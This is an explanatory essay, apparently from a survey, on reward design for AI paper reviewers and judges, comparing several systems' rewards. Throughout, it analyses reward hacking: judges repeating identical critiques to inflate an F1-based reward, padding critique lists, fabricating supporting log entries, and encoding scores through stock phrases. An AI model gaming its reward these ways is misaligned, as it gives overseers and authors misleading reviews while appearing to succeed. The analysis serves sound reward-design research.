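The rollout that earns the highest reward has text and a score that disagree by three points. Swapping the scores also leaves each pair's total at 1.01, because the careful review adds 0.5 whatever score follows it. Changing the weights would alter how much the text and the score each count, but the reward still wouldn't require them to match.

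The ablation showed that the judge improved ReviewRL's text, but once the model's reviews beat the references every time, all rollouts get the same reward from the judge and only the rating separates them. A model can reach that point through better criticism or through anything else the judge favors, such as extra length.

A developer could add a criterion that the rating must follow from the review. That would penalise the contradictory rollout in the table, but a model could satisfy it by guessing the score first and then writing a review to fit it.

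### Multiplying the rewards

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the two rewards in their judge of chatbot answers. The outcome reward is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the wrong one. The rationale reward compares the judge's ordered list of reasons with the human experts' points:

rationale reward = (1/H) × Σ P(k) × m(k)

H is the number of points the human experts made, m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of those points and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, it would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16, so the reward is higher when the matching reasons come first. The reward is zero if the judge makes the wrong choice, however good its reasons, or if none of its reasons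 match.

This design mainly addresses missing grounds, and it worked well on the kind of data used in training. Rationale consistency rose from 0.2505 to 0.3718, whereas outcome-only training had lowered it. In a typical comparison, the judge found about 1.6 of the 4.4 points humans had made, up from 1.1. One-sided praise almost disappeared, and 98.7% of the reasons cited evidence.

The gain barely carried over to creative writing, where consistency rose from 0.2385 to 0.2526. With 207 test cases, that difference could easily be noise. But the multiplied reward prevented the large drop that outcome-only training caused there.

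The verdicts improved too. The smaller judge scored six points higher than outcome-only training across two benchmarks, mostly because of JudgeBench, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where it was right 79.1% of the time instead of 70.0%. A larger judge averaged 84.6% on the two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% for outcome-only training. A chatbot trained with the larger judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-only judge.

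Wang, Liu and colleagues credit these gains to better reasoning. Another possible cause is that the multiplied reward gives the model more to learn from. If all the rollouts for a comparison make the correct choice, an outcome-only reward gives them the same score and the model learns nothing from them, but the multiplied reward still separates them by their reasons. A control with some other fine-grained reward would show how much of the gain comes from this extra signal.

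The team also tried rewarding only the reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, though the researchers don't report how often. This is the reverse of the problem with a rating reward. Because the verdict wasn't rewarded, training didn't push it to match the text, even though the text came first and was improving.

Multiplication wouldn't fully solve the problem for paper reviews. When a judge compares two answers, a good list of their faults usually shows which is better, but a list of a paper's faults doesn't determine its rating. The harsh reviewer of the rainfall paper could name every fault that the human reviewers found, state a 7 and earn nearly the full reward, even though its text reads like a 4. The human lists in this experiment include only faults, so a version for papers would also need strengths and how much each point mattered to the reviewers.

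The rationale reward also has a loophole, because reasons at the end of the list can't lower it. A judge can put its strongest reasons first and then add guesses. The researchers limited the list to five reasons in testing but not in training. They don't report any padding, and the high share of reasons that cite evidence suggests that the judge didn't pad its lists with generic remarks.

### Matching human critiques

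Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus for the critique instead of multiplying rewards. Their judge earns 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a correct choice, and up to 1 more if its critique also matches the human one closely enough.

The difference matters for lucky guesses. Suppose a judge produces four rollouts: a correct choice with a sound critique, a correct choice with a poor one, and two wrong choices. If the sound critique earns the largest possible bonus, the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The rollout with the poor critique then has an advantage of +0.30, so the bonus still reinforces the lucky guess, though less than the correct choice with a sound critique. If the rewards were multiplied instead, with a rationale reward of 0.4 for the sound critique and 0 for the poor one, they would be 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The rollout with the poor critique would then have an advantage of −0.58, which discourages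 the lucky guess.

The bonus improved accuracy modestly. The published average over seven benchmarks is 64.8%, but the seven individual scores average only 63.4%. Without the bonus the average was 61.6%, so the gain is about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the published average. Rewarding good critiques even when the choice was wrong gave 62.8%, so restricting the bonus to correct choices added about 0.6 points. Without that restriction, the match with human critiques also stopped improving, or even declined, late in training.

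The judge also learned to exploit the reward for matching. At first this reward measured only recall, so the judge wrote too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

The team then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for precision. After long training, the judge began to repeat identical critiques, and the reward for critiques kept rising while accuracy fell.

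Repetition can raise F1 if the model doing the matching counts every copy. Suppose the human critique makes two main points, and the judge makes four remarks, one of which matches a main point. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the judge repeats the matching remark five more times, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57, which earns the bonus even though the judge has added no new points.

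The researchers fixed this by telling the matching model to check for repetition first. One-to-one matching, which Wang, Liu and colleagues use, would also prevent it, because every extra copy would count as a failed match. In the example, F1 would drop to 0.18.

For paper reviews, a reward for matching human critiques also gives the model no credit for raising a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, and may even penalise it for doing so.

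### ActReview's rubrics for individual weaknesses

*ActReview* rewards specific criticism without requiring it to repeat a human review. The model receives a paper and a type of weakness, such as missing theoretical justification, and states what is wrong. In a separate task, it receives a stated fault and suggests what to revise, where and how.

For each reinforcement learning example, GPT-5.4 writes a rubric specific to that paper and weakness. It works from a human-written reference, a reference it wrote itself, and several outputs from the SFT model, so the rubric can cover the mistakes that model tends to make. An output that breaks any of the rubric's hard constraints gets zero reward. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted score for the remaining requirements, and GPT-5.4 judges the ones that depend on meaning.

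The ablation compares this reward with simpler ones:

| Training | Accuracy of stated faults | Overall quality of stated faults | Actionability of suggestions | Overall quality of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One fixed rubric for each task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Direct score from a judge | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for each paper and weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

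Using a rubric to reward the text doesn't guarantee better reviews. The fixed rubric did worse than SFT on three of the four measures. It uses the same criteria for every paper, so it can't specify which experiment a particular paper is missing or which section needs changing.

GPT-5.4 also produced the scores in this table, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. In a human evaluation, people preferred the finished model to earlier specialised reviewers, but they did not compare the different rewards. One automatic measure of the specificity of stated faults fell from 0.96 to 0.57 during reinforcement learning, possibly in part because the model stated fewer faults per example (1.24, down from 1.74).

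Specific criticism can also be wrong. In a check of 175 examples from newer papers, 28% of the finished model's outputs contained a technical error and about 6% contained a severe one, although other systems did no better. In 360 cases where nothing in the paper supported the requested type of weakness, the model declined to state a fault 78.3% of the time. In the rest, it presumably criticised the paper for a problem the paper didn't have.

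ActReview addresses only missing grounds. It produces no score, so its criticisms cannot agree with or influence one. Its training data would also make it poorly suited to explaining a score. The training examples come from weaknesses that authors answered in their replies, and the benchmark keeps only those with a concrete revision. A fatal flaw in the method or a lack of novelty often has no such remedy, yet it may be the main reason for a low score. A reviewer trained this way could list fixable problems and omit the one that decided the rating.

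### Requiring cited evidence in ProReviewer

ProReviewer requires each strength or weakness to cite an entry in the agent's log. The program rejects any point that cites nothing or cites an entry that doesn't exist, and the agent loses reward for invalid references.

These automatic checks can't verify that the cited entry supports the point, so *ProReviewer* includes a human audit. Two experts examined 120 strengths and weaknesses from reviews of 30 papers, along with the 172 log entries they cited. The entries supported 98.3% of the points, and 87.2% of the entries accurately reflected the paper. Only 84.2% of the points had cited entries that supported the point and were all accurate.

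Most failures therefore occurred when the agent recorded information from the paper in the log. The agent sometimes read a number from the wrong row or column of a table. In other cases it recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper didn't give. One review criticised the limited computational savings of a method for shrinking neural networks, and said they were limited because the attention layers accounted for most of the remaining computation. A log entry supported this explanation, but the cited passage in the paper did not establish it.

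The 98.3% offers limited reassurance because the same agent writes both the entries and the review. In one of the published examples, the weakness closely restates the entry it cites. A model could easily learn to write an entry just to support a point in the review and then cite it. The link from entry to paper is harder to fake, but the program doesn't check it, and only the judge's reward for grounding encourages it.

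An accurate entry can also support a trivial criticism. The audit did not assess whether the criticisms were important or whether the review left out a more serious problem.

ProReviewer's log directly addresses unsupported claims, but a well-supported review can still end in a score that doesn't follow from the log. The score needs no citation, the audit did not cover it, and its reward is a separate term in the total reward.

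The design makes the log more likely to influence a late score. At each step, the agent's input contains only the log, the latest passage it has read, the title and the table of contents. If it enters the score at the end, most of its information about the paper has to come from the log. But it can enter the score earlier, and even a late score could depend on the number of sections or on a note that the paper "looks like a 5".

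Removing the log lowered score alignment from 0.88 to 0.59, but this drop doesn't show how much the log's content influences the score. An alignment of 0.59 means an average error of 3.7 points, far worse than a constant guess. The version without the log probably lacked calibration to the rating scale as well as the log's evidence.

A stricter version could calculate the score only after the agent has finished reading, and only from verified log entries. Training would need a separate check that the entries are accurate, because otherwise the agent could earn the rating reward by recording whatever produces a score that matches the human rating.

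### Rewarding the text-derived score

A more direct solution is to calculate the rating reward from the text-derived score t, which a separate reader assigns from the review alone. ReviewRL's formula would then compare t with the human average s:

reward = exp(−(s − t)² / 2σ²)

The system can also report t as its final score, so the text influences the score and the two can't conflict. The reader must stay fixed or learn only from human reviews. Otherwise it could learn to give the right score for whatever the model writes.

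ReviewRL, ProReviewer and ReviewGuard calculate their rating rewards from the stated score instead. The closest existing design is RubricReviewer by Guo and colleagues, whose final stage predicts the score from the written judgements and the paper's abstract. That stage is trained by supervised fine-tuning, and its accuracy doesn't affect the training of the stage that writes the judgements. The writing stage therefore gets no reward for slipping the score into the text, but also none for including the reasons that would make the score predictable. REAL does reward a judge's text for leading to an accurate score, but the judge still has the answer it is grading as input when it gives the score.

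The rainfall paper shows what the new reward would change. Its average human rating was 6.7, and all three AI reviewers stated a 7.

| AI reviewer | Text-derived score | Reward from stated score | Reward from text-derived score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 4 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Balanced | 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hollow | 7 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The harsh reviewer loses nearly all its reward, which fixes the disagreement, but the hollow reviewer loses none because the reader never sees the paper and can't tell that the reasons are false. In this case, invented praise even earns more reward than accurate criticism.

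The main weakness is that a model can signal the score through stock phrases. It could guess a 6 from the paper's length and then write "a solid contribution with some minor concerns". For a 3, it could write "the work is not yet ready". With six possible ratings, the model needs only six phrases, and the rest of the review can be about anything that doesn't confuse the reader. The text would then determine the final score, but the reasons it gives would be unrelated to that score.

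Training could favour these phrases even over good arguments, because a reader can infer the intended score from them more reliably. Suppose the intended score is correct. With σ = 1, if the reader's interpretation of a careful argument varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected reward is 0.71. If a stock phrase reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points, the expected reward is 0.98. Ordinary reinforcement would therefore make stock phrases more common, even without any intent to deceive.

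Stock phrases can develop even if the reader stays fixed, because the reader has already learned from human reviews which phrases go with which ratings. Updating the reader on the model's own reviews and the human ratings of those papers would make this problem worse, because the reader could then learn any new code the model developed. Removing explicit recommendations would help only with the most obvious phrases, and paraphrasing could preserve a tone that indicates the score.

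A better defence would be to reduce the review to a list of specific claims about the paper, remove the false ones, and show the reader only the rest. The hollow reviewer could then no longer rely on invented experiments or general praise. A model could still signal a score by choosing which true claims to include, but authors and area chairs would at least get accurate criticisms.

Researchers can also test for stock phrases directly by deleting every paper-specific statement from the reviews and giving the reader only the general remarks. If the reader still recovers the scores about as well as before, the specific reasons add little. General remarks in human reviews will also reveal the scores to some extent, so researchers need to run the same test on human reviews and on the model's own reviews from before reinforcement learning.
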